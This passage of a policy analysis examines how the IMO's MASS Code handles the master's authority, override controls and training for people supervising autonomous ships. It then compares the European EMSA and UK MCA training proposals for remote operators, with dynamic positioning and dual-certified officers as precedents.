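Elsewhere in the Code, IMO requires independent checks. The means of detecting a fire and the means of confirming it should be independent of each other, and a separate function or a person should be able to supervise the system that monitors stability. The navigation chapter has no equivalent check on the ship's position or its picture of the traffic. A designer may still add one, because every ship needs a risk assessment and the resulting safeguards should mostly be independent. But an explicit rule would be better, since a master without a second source can check the software's reasoning but not the data it uses.

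The duty to verify is clearer before departure. The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. This check might have caught the unsafe routes on CFL Performer and Ovit, but only if each master had known how to use the checking page.

During the voyage, the system may depart from the planned route within preset limits, and should alert the master if conditions call for a deviation from the plan. The Code does not make clear whether a turn to avoid another ship counts as a change that needs approval. If it does, the master could receive frequent requests for approval in busy waters.

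### Where the master has to be

The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, "even if not on board the ship", according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The master should also receive the ship's alerts at all times and keep the overriding authority that masters have on conventional ships. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be in charge at a time. A master who takes command from a centre first needs enough time to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship.

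If crew or other people are on board, the master should be on board too. A company therefore cannot move the master ashore after cutting a crew from five to two, or even when the ship needs only a technician on board. This protects the people on the ship, because someone with full authority is there to deal with a fire or an injury. On many autonomous ships, the master will therefore supervise from the bridge and can still look out of the window.

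The rule is hard to reconcile with the chapter on search and rescue, because an uncrewed ship that picks up survivors has people on board but no master. That chapter provides for survivors to communicate with the remote operations centre, so IMO presumably did not intend to require a master to join them. The mandatory version of the Code could make an exception for rescued survivors.

A ship can have only one master at a time, but the Code does not specify whether one person can be master of several ships at once. It allows a centre to operate more than one ship, provided that each has its own document setting the minimum crew and the flag states involved approve a common plan for the watches. Adding a second ship may reopen the original approval. The Code sets no maximum, so a flag state has to decide the limit, which it could do by calculating how often two ships would need help at once.

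### What designers should provide

Under the Code's only sentence on human-centred design, designers should take into account "the characteristics and competence of expected users", along with the users' tasks and working environment, throughout the system's life. If the expected users are masters with ordinary certificates, a system that only a software engineer could supervise does not meet this provision. The designer would have to change the system instead of waiting for better-educated masters.

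The provision may have less force in practice because the Code includes no test for it. Under the Code, remote operators should help validate the system in realistic situations before certification, but masters on board are not mentioned in this context. Validation also comes late, when operators may still find a confusing menu but the company is unlikely to change how work is divided between people and software.

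The Code covers transparency in one sentence of the design chapter and at greater length in the software chapter. IMO asks that people be able to follow and explain every decision the software makes, for as long as it is in use. "Relevant personnel" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates. If masters count as relevant personnel, this is the closest the Code comes to requiring them to have a technical background.

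But the Code does not define "relevant" or "appropriate". A flag state could reasonably decide that an engineer ashore needs to understand the development process, while the master needs only a clear display. In the earlier crossing example, knowing how the makers developed the software would not have revealed its 0.5 nm limit.

The passage may put more pressure on manufacturers. It calls for methods and data sources that others can audit, whereas Wärtsilä kept AIM's algorithm secret even from researchers testing it. A manufacturer might satisfy the Code by showing its method to an approval body in confidence, but that would do little to help the crew. It is also unclear how anyone could approve a neural network under a rule that requires an explanation for every decision.

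The override provision is more concrete. The means of overriding an autonomous navigation system should be "simple to operate, independent of the systems that they control", and give control immediately. On Manawanui, such an override might have saved the crew from moving thruster controls that had no effect. But crews need practice with even a simple control, as the crew of John S. McCain showed when they misunderstood their red button.

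For remotely operated ships, IMO adds that only one place can have control at a time, and that both the ship and the centre should clearly show which place has control. An inspector would have to judge whether an indicator like the small green text on John S. McCain was clear enough. An immediate override only removes the delay in getting control, so an operator who needs two minutes to understand the traffic would still need that time.

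### STCW as a minimum

Chapter 14 of the Code sets out its rules on competence, and paragraph 14.1.2 lets flag states consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for jobs in a remote operations centre. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) highlights this provision. The standards were written for conventional ships, and the table for masters does not cover how navigation software reaches a decision. A master could therefore meet the standards in full without being able to understand and verify what an autonomous ship is doing.

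Later paragraphs of the same chapter are stricter. Remote operators at every level should have qualifications at least equal to those STCW requires, plus further training. Crew on board, including the master, should have additional training in the technology on their ship and evidence that they can operate it. A flag state that accepted only a conventional certificate would not be following the Code.

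STCW is therefore a minimum. The Code's main weakness is that it sets no syllabus, number of hours or examination for the additional training. Ovit's officers had certificates for the exact ECDIS on their ship, and these would probably have counted as evidence of training.

Chapter 14 does improve on the conventional rules in several ways:

- Training in remote operations should include an assessment, and should enable operators to understand the systems on the ship and in the centre.
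- An operator assigned to a ship should become familiar with its equipment, procedures and characteristics, for emergencies as well as routine work.
- Crews on board and operators ashore should practise system failures together.
- Companies should arrange watchkeeping duties so that people stay attentive.

The joint drills may be the most useful of these, because few of the ECDIS users in the British and Danish study had practised diagnosing faults. The provision on attentiveness is also sensible, but the Code includes no method for achieving it.

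Chapter 14 also lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that STCW's watchkeeping rules can apply there. One delegation argued that nobody had enough experience of these centres to justify this, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The working group kept the paragraph, which gives operators familiar rules, but those rules were written for people who can look out of the window and feel the ship move.

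### What happened to the 2025 proposals

An earlier draft of the Code was more specific about training. Among other things, it would have required remote operators to know:

- the design domain of the ship's autonomous systems
- how to take over control without delay
- how the ship's systems and its crew divide the work
- "the dangers of over-reliance on automated systems"

In March 2025, Germany prepared a submission to replace this text, co-sponsored by the Netherlands, Spain, the UK, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute. Although some co-sponsors represent masters and other seafarers, the draft, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), proposed replacing the list of competences with a general statement that training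 should enable operators to understand the ship's systems. The adopted Code has similar wording.

The sponsors argued that ships would differ too much for a single list, and that IMO could write detailed standards once it had some experience. They cited IMO's code for polar waters, which also sets only general training requirements. They also wanted remote operators to hold full STCW qualifications, with remote operation as an addition, to avoid a two-tier system of operators and seafarers.

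| Subject | Draft of March 2025 | Adopted Code |
|---|---|---|
| Master on board when other people are | Required | Kept |
| Remote operators' qualifications | STCW as a minimum, plus training in remote operation | Kept |
| Knowledge of documents | Includes those on failure modes | Kept, but without examples |
| Operators' workload | Not too many systems and interfaces for one person | Moved to the approval process, where authorities should be able to evaluate workload |
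| Remote work as sea service when renewing a certificate | Deleted | Flag states may allow it |
| Training on board in the ship's own autonomous systems | Left to existing STCW rules | Added, with evidence of ability |

More than a year of negotiation separated the draft from the adopted Code, so similar wording does not prove that the sponsors secured what they wanted. The Code differs from their proposal on two points. The last row of the table shows an improvement for masters on board. The row above it shows a change that carries some risk, because a master could work ashore for years, renew the certificate and then take command of a crewed ship. This risk is hard to judge because nobody has measured how quickly handling skills fade.

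The sponsors were right that a detailed syllabus would have been premature, but the items listed above would apply to almost any autonomous ship, whatever its technology. The last item also had a precedent, since STCW already requires watch officers to know the dangers of over-relying on ARPA and ECDIS, and Chan's results support including it.

The Cook Islands also told the IMO committee in May 2026 that the Code gave too little consideration to the human element, and asked what would happen to seafarers who lost their jobs. Saudi Arabia had proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code, but the committee postponed that until after adoption.

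### Goals or detailed rules

IMO wrote much of the Code as goals. The navigation chapter, for instance, has the goal of safe navigation, followed by the functions the ship should perform and how well IMO expects it to perform them. A company can choose any technology that meets these expectations, provided the flag state agrees.

Liam Talbot, an engineer who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology, defends this approach in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*. He argues that autonomous vessels range from small survey craft to large ships and that the technology is changing too quickly for rules based on particular solutions. Experience with ECDIS supports his argument, because a detailed standard required every manufacturer to use the same troublesome alarm.

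The disadvantage is that someone else has to supply the missing numbers. For example, the Code's guidance suggests that a ship's envelope might allow no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles. Talbot describes the design domain as the clearest example of the difficulty. Engineers must decide which measurements mark its boundary, how the ship will detect that it is getting close, and what evidence shows that the fallback state is safe. He warns that the industry may become fragmented if every operator, supplier and regulator answers these questions separately.

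Fragmentation would be hard on masters, who change ships and already must learn different menus and terms for each make of ECDIS. Autonomous navigation systems could differ in what they do, not just in how they look. Some governments would also struggle to judge these systems. Delegations told IMO that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships.

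Goals are a reasonable choice for equipment, which varies and will improve, but they work less well for training. A certificate is useful because it means roughly the same thing in every country. Under the present Code, however, one flag state could accept a day's course where another requires a month.

IMO could also make the approval process stricter without prescribing any technology. A company's test plan should already cover unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states, but the list does not include a timed takeover by a person. The Code could require tests in which ordinary masters, not the manufacturer's staff, have to take over in realistic scenarios in the time available. If most of them failed, the flag state would have evidence that the display, the training or the number of ships per operator had to change.

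### The timetable to 2032

IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Governments and companies will first report how the voluntary version works, in an experience-building phase. In May 2026 the committee ran out of time to design this phase and left it to its next session, in December. No outcome from that session was public by 5 December.

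The IMO reports that several delegations called the 2032 date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that the date was ambitious but kept it for now. gCaptain describes the timetable as compressed for an industry where regulatory change usually takes decades.

The training plan starts with general provisions in the Code, followed by guidance during the experience-building phase and, later, mandatory standards. IMO has not decided which of its instruments will contain those standards, so they may not be in STCW.

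The review of STCW has moved from listing gaps to drafting amendments. According to DNV's summary of the February 2026 meeting, much is still undecided, including whether ECDIS training is sufficient and what digital skills officers will need. The responsible sub-committee meets again in 2027.

IMO expects to approve the revised STCW in 2029 or 2030, while the Nautical Institute expects the experience-building phase to end in 2030. The people revising the master's certificate may therefore finish before they have most of the evidence from autonomous ships.

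The usefulness of that evidence will depend partly on the reporting template that the December session was due to work on, including the data that governments should collect. If the template records only accidents and equipment faults, IMO will learn little about masters. If it also records each takeover, the time available, what the display showed, and the person's background and hours of training on the system, IMO could compare masters with and without technical training on working ships.

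## Training standards for remote operators

Chapter 14 of the MASS Code requires extra training for the people who supervise autonomous ships, but flag states have to decide what it contains. Two detailed proposals already exist. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), sets out roles, competences and courses. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency published its *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* in June 2025.

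Both proposals would have navigators qualify as seafarers first, then learn much more about data links, sensors and automation than a master's certificate requires. The proposals are based on expert opinion, not on tests of how well people supervise ships.

### Who does what in the centre

Jung and colleagues divided the running of a ship into tasks and sorted them by the kind of attention they need. Monitoring requires an overview of several ships or systems, while direct control, such as bringing a ship alongside, requires concentration on one. The researchers concluded that nobody can do both at once, so they assigned them to different people.

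| Role | Main work |
|---|---|
| Navigator | Monitors ships and starts countermeasures |
| Senior navigator | Steers, berths and anchors ships |
| Engineer | Checks machinery, refuelling and maintenance |
| Senior engineer | Coordinates maintenance and analyses technical failures |
| System administrator | Keeps computers, data and communications working |
| Fleet supervisor | Oversees ships and staff, and must be a qualified senior navigator |

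A centre for uncrewed ships needs at least four people: a fleet supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and a system administrator. In an example from Jung and colleagues, four ferries on a short crossing all dock at once, so the centre has four senior navigators to steer them and a fifth in reserve. Two more people monitor the ferries, two senior engineers watch the machinery, and a supervisor and a system administrator bring the shift to about 11 people. The researchers also expect any ship with passengers to carry a crew trained in ship safety, so such a centre might save the ferry company few staff, if any.

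Handing control to a senior navigator also takes time. In the earlier example of a ship meeting a ferry in a fjord, an operator with no other ship to handle had one minute to spare. If the senior navigator needed more than a minute to understand the scene, they would be too late. The study's role descriptions limit ordinary navigators to monitoring, but its competence tables require them to be able to take over manually. The second requirement is safer because the person already watching the ship can act at once.

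In their model, Jung and colleagues replaced the master of an uncrewed ship with a fleet supervisor, who could be responsible for several ships. This no longer fits the international rules, because the MASS Code, adopted three years later, requires a master for every ship.

The UK framework is simpler. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025), it covers only navigators, at an operational and a management level, and a management-level operator may serve as master. It has no engineering role yet, but operators can ask engineers, technicians or other specialists for help during a watch. This is reasonable for small survey boats, which have little machinery, but only if a specialist is available when needed.

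| | European study | UK framework |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels | 30 m or longer, with or without crew | Uncrewed, under 24 m and under 500 gross tonnage |
| Entry certificate | STCW, with alternatives for system administrators | STCW, workboat or fishing |
| First course | 15 weeks | 40 hours |
| Time in service | 15 weeks | 120 hours over at least 15 days |
| Course for senior staff | 15 weeks, plus 8 in service | 40 hours |
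| Status | Proposal for discussion | Voluntary pilot |

Under the European proposal, a senior navigator would need 53 weeks of training, or about 2,100 hours at 40 hours a week, compared with 200 hours under the UK framework. The difference is partly due to the size of the ships. UK operators also need training on their own company, centre and vessel, for which the framework sets no minimum. But a tenfold gap suggests that nobody yet knows how much training the job takes.

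### What a navigator would have to know

*CMOROC Appendix E* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) contains the European competence tables. Each entry has a grade on a six-point scale of learning, on which 2 means understanding, 4 means analysing and 5 means evaluating. An ordinary navigator needs level 2 for the basics and limits of automation, and level 4 for judging how reliable a sensor is, interpreting errors correctly and adjusting the automation's navigational settings.

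Some of these competences would have helped in earlier cases. A navigator able to "assess interdependencies between different elements of information" might have noticed the weakness in Royal Majesty's position alarm. Knowing how to adjust navigational settings would help a master find the 0.5 nautical mile limit that kept the ship in the crossing example from turning.

The table for senior navigators also applies to masters of autonomous ships, and it is much more demanding. They should be able to analyse system parameters and communication protocols "to identify the root cause of failures" at level 4, as should junior engineers. Senior navigators should also be able to improve the human-machine interface and work out alarm thresholds from operating data. These are jobs for a designer, and if a master has to do them at sea, the system is probably badly designed.

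The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the study's own reasoning. Jung and colleagues argue that combining nautical and technical expertise in one person would reduce the depth of that person's knowledge, so they make the engineer a separate role. A better test would be whether a master can tell that the position data is faulty and keep the ship safe while an engineer finds the cause.

The operational table in the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* concentrates on the connection to the ship, with 16 items on the data link and 14 on computers and cyber security. One item specifically concerns the duty to intervene in automated and autonomous functions, and another covers the manual override. This emphasis suits operators who steer boats from shore, but it would be poor preparation for supervising software that chooses its own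 manoeuvres.

Two of the UK items show how hard it is to choose the right technical knowledge:

- Operators must be able to "explain the function of software version control", and assessors check that they identify and record the version in use. This could matter a great deal, because an update may change how a ship behaves and make the operator's mental model wrong. But recording a version number does not tell the operator what changed. A short note from the manufacturer would be more useful.
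- Operators must apply failure modes and effects analysis while a system is failing. Engineers normally carry out this analysis in advance. An operator with a minute to act needs its results, such as a list of which displays to distrust when the GPS signal is lost.

None of the European tables mentions machine learning, sensor fusion or automation bias by name. Navigators have to explain the challenges people face in highly automated systems and use "behavioural techniques" to maintain situational awareness, but their table does not specify any techniques. In the Newcastle experiment, a short video on human behaviour helped people notice a fault, which suggests that the tables should cover this subject in more detail.

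### How the candidates would qualify

The UK table also gives criteria for assessing each competence. To pass the item on intervention, a candidate must correctly explain what an automated system can and cannot do, and recognise when to step in. This is the right skill to assess, but the table does not specify how many faults the candidate should face, how obvious they should be or how quickly the candidate must react.

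Every item lists the same four methods of assessment: an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination. Assessors need evidence from only "one or more" of them. A training provider could therefore assess the duty to intervene with a written exam alone, which would show whether a candidate knows the duty but not whether they would notice a fault.

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) requires providers to choose a method that suits the competence, train their instructors in the pass criteria and set a maximum time for each practical assessment. They must also have enough questions for four different written papers and review them every year. These are good rules, but each provider sets its own criteria and time limits, so one may pass an operator whom another would fail.

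Training time is also short. The operational table has at least 97 items, and the first course may last only 40 hours, which leaves less than 25 minutes per item, including assessment. IMO's generic course on ECDIS, a single piece of equipment, was also 40 hours long. Providers may teach for longer, but price competition could discourage them.

The simulators have to reproduce weak connections, failed equipment, emergencies and security incidents, but not navigation software that runs normally and picks a bad manoeuvre. An operator could therefore complete the course without practising for this situation, in which no alarm sounds. A provider with suitable software could add a few such runs at little cost.

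Instructors must hold a seafaring certificate and a remote operator certificate, and have at least 400 hours' service in a centre. Specialists may teach cyber security, data communications and autonomous systems, but only under a qualified instructor's supervision. Few people know both seafaring and these technical subjects well, so it makes sense to bring in specialists. However, the supervising instructor may know less about autonomous systems than the specialist teaching the lesson.

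The European tables follow the STCW tables but leave out the columns for methods of demonstrating competence and criteria for evaluating it. Jung and colleagues put the examination formats in a separate catalogue of course modules. They describe the curricula as a starting point for discussion because too little is known about future ships to settle the details.

Keeping a UK certificate valid takes little practice. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) requires 400 hours of service over at least 50 days in five years, an average of 80 hours a year, plus a refresher course. An operator could meet this requirement without ever taking over from an automated system, because the framework counts hours on watch, not interventions.

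### MASSPeople and the UK pilot

Work on the missing standards began several years before the MASS Code. Windtech International reports that the survey company Fugro launched MASSPeople, an international working group on training standards, in partnership with the training company SeaBot XR and the UK agency. The group wanted to recommend new competences for STCW. One of its members, Ross Macfarlane, told IMarEST (2023) that people and skills are always the last things anyone considers when laws change to admit new technology.

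MASSPeople brought a paper to an IMO working group on the gaps between STCW and the work of remote operators. It proposed competence standards at all three STCW levels (support, operational and management). The European study leaves out the support level, and the UK framework covers only the operational and management levels. Leaving out the support level may matter on ships with small crews, where a deckhand could be the only person near a jammed camera or a smoking cable.

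Fugro and SeaBot Maritime were both in the group that developed the UK framework, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MCA Remote Operator Training and Certification* (2025). Both now run approved courses. It made sense to include them, because they have more experience of remote operation than almost anyone. But companies that sell or need these courses also have an interest in what the standard contains, which is another reason to test the results independently.

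The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Generic MASS Remote Operator Training Course* (2026) lists four approved providers as of August 2026, all in the UK: Fugro, SeaBot Maritime, Subsea Xplorer and the Royal Navy, whose course is closed to the public. The agency's list of approved training providers, updated on 2 December 2026, still puts the course under MGN 703, the older guidance that the pilot leaves unchanged, so it is unclear how closely the approved courses follow the new tables.

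### Must a remote operator go to sea first?

Both proposals make a seafaring certificate the entry requirement for navigators. Jung and colleagues compared the tasks in a remote centre with five STCW tables and concluded that operators need nearly everything in them. They report that it was clear in all their discussions with experts that running a ship from shore also requires the skills for running one at sea. The seafarers' organisations that commented on the draft MASS Code in 2025 took the same view.

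The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency agrees in principle but accepts a wider range of certificates. An operator may have qualified on workboats or fishing vessels instead of under the STCW rules for merchant ships. *MGN 703* already applies the training requirements for crewed workboats to people who operate uncrewed ones. This flexibility seems sensible for small boats near the coast, because a fishing skipper may know the local waters and traffic better than a container ship's master.

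The main argument for the requirement is that earning a certificate develops judgement that a short course cannot. An operator has to know how much room a ship needs to turn, what another officer will expect, and when a position looks wrong. The Plymouth exercises support this argument, since senior navigators were much quicker to notice a false position.

The main argument against requiring a certificate is that it takes years to earn and covers much that an operator ashore will not use. In the NTNU takeover experiment, navigators did no better overall than gamers. The experiment was too small to show that sea experience is unnecessary, but it makes the claim that nearly all of STCW is essential seem too strong.

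The requirement could also become harder to meet. If uncrewed ships replace crewed ones, trainees will have fewer places to gain the sea time for a first certificate, yet each new remote centre will need people who have it. The UK counts service in a remote centre towards renewing a certificate, which will keep existing officers qualified but won't qualify new ones.

Jung and colleagues already make an exception for system administrators. They base the role on the electro-technical officer but suggest that electronic engineering or computer science could also be an excellent background. They expect centres to need more system administrators and perhaps fewer engineers as ships depend more on networks. The exception is easier to accept because a navigator remains in charge of the traffic.

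The UK courses could test the entry requirement by letting some observers take the assessments for research, without awarding them a certificate. Providers may admit up to two observers for every eight candidates, and the observers need no maritime certificate, but at present they may not take the assessments. If they did, the agency could see which parts they failed. They might manage a data link well but judge a crossing ship badly, in which case a shorter course in seamanship could replace some of the sea time.

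### One expert or a team

A centre can require one person to have all the necessary knowledge or divide it among several people. Jung and colleagues chose a team, partly because the work is varied and partly because engineering and navigation each take years to learn. The UK operator can also call on specialists. Massterly's three-ship trial divided the work in a similar way, with an engineer ashore and navigators on board.

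Whether a remote operator can rely on calling an expert depends on how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. An officer on Royal Majesty who suspected the GPS receiver would have had plenty of time to ask one. On John S. McCain, an expert in the next room might have helped, but one reached by telephone probably could not have.

A sample checklist in the UK guidance shows the risk of relying too heavily on colleagues. When control systems fail at the centre, informing the engineers is second on the list, and checking the traffic and hazards around the ship is twelfth. The list may not be a strict sequence, and providers have to adapt it. Even so, the traffic check should come first, because an operator who followed the list in order could lose critical time contacting the engineers.

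The person at the controls needs to know the ship's limits, its current mode, which displays share a source, and how to put the ship in a fallback state. Another team member can know why the software lost a target or how to restore a server. Dividing the knowledge this way shortens training, provided that the team practises together and each member knows what the others can answer.

Jung and colleagues propose that a separate response team, with its own control station, take over a ship in an emergency so that the other operators can keep watching their ships. This solves the workload problem better than extra training would. It is also expensive, because the experts have to be available at all hours for an event that may happen only a few times a year.

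### The example of dynamic positioning

Shipping already has one specialist qualification for supervising a computer that controls a ship, that of the dynamic positioning (DP) operator. DP holds a vessel over a chosen spot without an anchor, for example beside an oil platform or above a team of divers. The computer compares the ship's measured position with the chosen one, estimates the force of the wind and current, and adjusts the thrusters to balance them. The UK agency explains its own scheme by pointing out that a master can also be a DP operator and still be a master, and says the same should apply to a master who is also a remote operator.

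Like a remote operator, a DP operator watches a system that works well nearly all the time and may have to take over within seconds. One of the worst failures is a drive-off, in which the system pushes the ship away from its position. This can happen when the computer uses a false measurement and corrects an error that does not exist. As on Royal Majesty, the operator needs a second source of position to see what is wrong.

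The Nautical Institute runs the best-known certification scheme. A candidate first takes a basic course, then serves at sea with the equipment and completes a logbook of tasks. Next come a simulator course, which includes practice in emergencies, and more logged service. Finally, the ship's master must confirm that the candidate is suitable. The usual offshore route includes at least 120 days of dynamic positioning (DP) service, half before the simulator course and half after. The UK framework follows the same sequence of course, service and second course, but requires a minimum of 15 days' service.

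The order of the stages is the scheme's best feature. Candidates see how the system normally behaves before they face simulated failures, so they can compare the two. The later service gives them time to use what they learned.

Dynamic positioning (DP) is also a precedent for training operators from different backgrounds, since the scheme admits engineers and electro-technical officers as well as deck officers. People from either a technical or a deck background can learn to supervise this kind of automation. But holding a vessel in one position is a narrower task than crossing a busy strait, and an engineer at the DP desk usually has a navigator on the same bridge.

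Incident reports do not establish how well the training works. The International Marine Contractors Association, a trade body for offshore companies, collects voluntary reports from its members about ships that lost position or nearly did. Its yearly summaries generally list technical faults in thrusters, power supplies, computers and position sensors as the main cause more often than operator error. Human error is often a secondary cause, for instance when an operator responds badly to a failed sensor.

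This could mean that certified operators are good at their job, or only that thrusters break down often. The reports do not include the hours that ships spent in DP without trouble, or a comparison group of untrained operators. Someone also has to decide which cause was the main one. If a technician set up a sensor badly and the operator then missed the warning, the event could count as a technical fault or a human one.

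Companies can use incident reports to turn a real drive-off into a simulator exercise within months. Remote centres have no equally established collection of failure reports. If they pooled records of their failures, including cases in which an operator recovered in time, instructors would not have to invent faults, which may be much easier to spot than real ones.

### Officers qualified in both deck and engine work

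France and the Netherlands tried to give navigators a technical background more directly, by training officers for both the deck and the engine room. France began in the 1960s and the Netherlands in the 1980s. Graduates could keep watch in either department. If masters struggle mainly because they know too little engineering, these officers should have an advantage.

The combined certificate has lasted in both countries, but it has not replaced separate careers there or spread to most of the world. Many officers who qualify for both departments eventually settle in one, because becoming a master or a chief engineer requires long service in that department. France also offers routes that lead to only one department.

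Several obstacles probably kept other countries from also training officers for both the bridge and the engine room. Courses have to cover two syllabuses, and trainees split their sea time between the two jobs, so they learn each more slowly. Most shipping companies also recruit officers from many countries and organise their ships around two departments. An officer with both qualifications may have no position that uses both.

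The STCW convention also removes much of the financial incentive to train officers for both deck and engine work. It allows certificates that combine these functions, but countries may not use them to justify smaller crews or to have one person keep both watches at the same time. These limits protect crews from overwork, but they also mean that a company pays for a broader education without saving a salary.

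The combined certificate would fill only part of the training gap for autonomous ships, because its engineering half covers machinery and not navigation software. But an officer who has traced a fault through an engine's control system has learned to check which sensor a display depends on, and that habit carries over to the bridge.

French and Dutch officers could still help answer the question. Researchers could give officers with combined certificates and officers with ordinary deck certificates equal time on the equipment, then put them through the same simulated faults. Both groups would know how to navigate, so the comparison would be much fairer than one between navigators and gamers. Researchers would need to account for differences in age, nationality and sea time, since officers who divide their service between departments have spent less of it on the bridge.

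### Which proposals have been tested

Very little of this training has been tested by measuring operators' performance. The European study draws on workshops and interviews with more than 40 experts, according to EMSA's summary of the project. Experts are a good source on what the work involves, but a weaker one on how much training people need to do it well, since they may overvalue their own education. Sharma and Kim's 2021 study of navigators' competences was a survey, so it has the same problem.

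| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Teaching about automation bias and complacency | One simulator test, with a large effect on noticing a fault minutes later |
| A seafaring certificate first | Expert opinion, and simulator results that point in different directions |
| The European courses | Task analysis and expert opinion |
| The UK courses | Opinion from industry, colleges and the regulator |
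| A team of navigators, engineers and system administrators | Task analysis, and early experience in centres such as Massterly's |
| Courses alternating with logged service | Long use in dynamic positioning, without a comparison group |
| Combined deck and engine certificates | Long use on conventional ships |

The UK agency plans to review its framework every year using comments from industry and training providers, but it could learn more from the simulator assessments. Providers already have to record these and keep evidence for audits. If every provider included the same two or three hidden faults, the agency could compare how long candidates took to notice each one, whether they found the cause and what they did next. Providers could also record, at no extra cost, whether each candidate came from merchant ships, workboats or fishing. Repeating the faults at the five-year refresher course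 would show how much candidates had forgotten.
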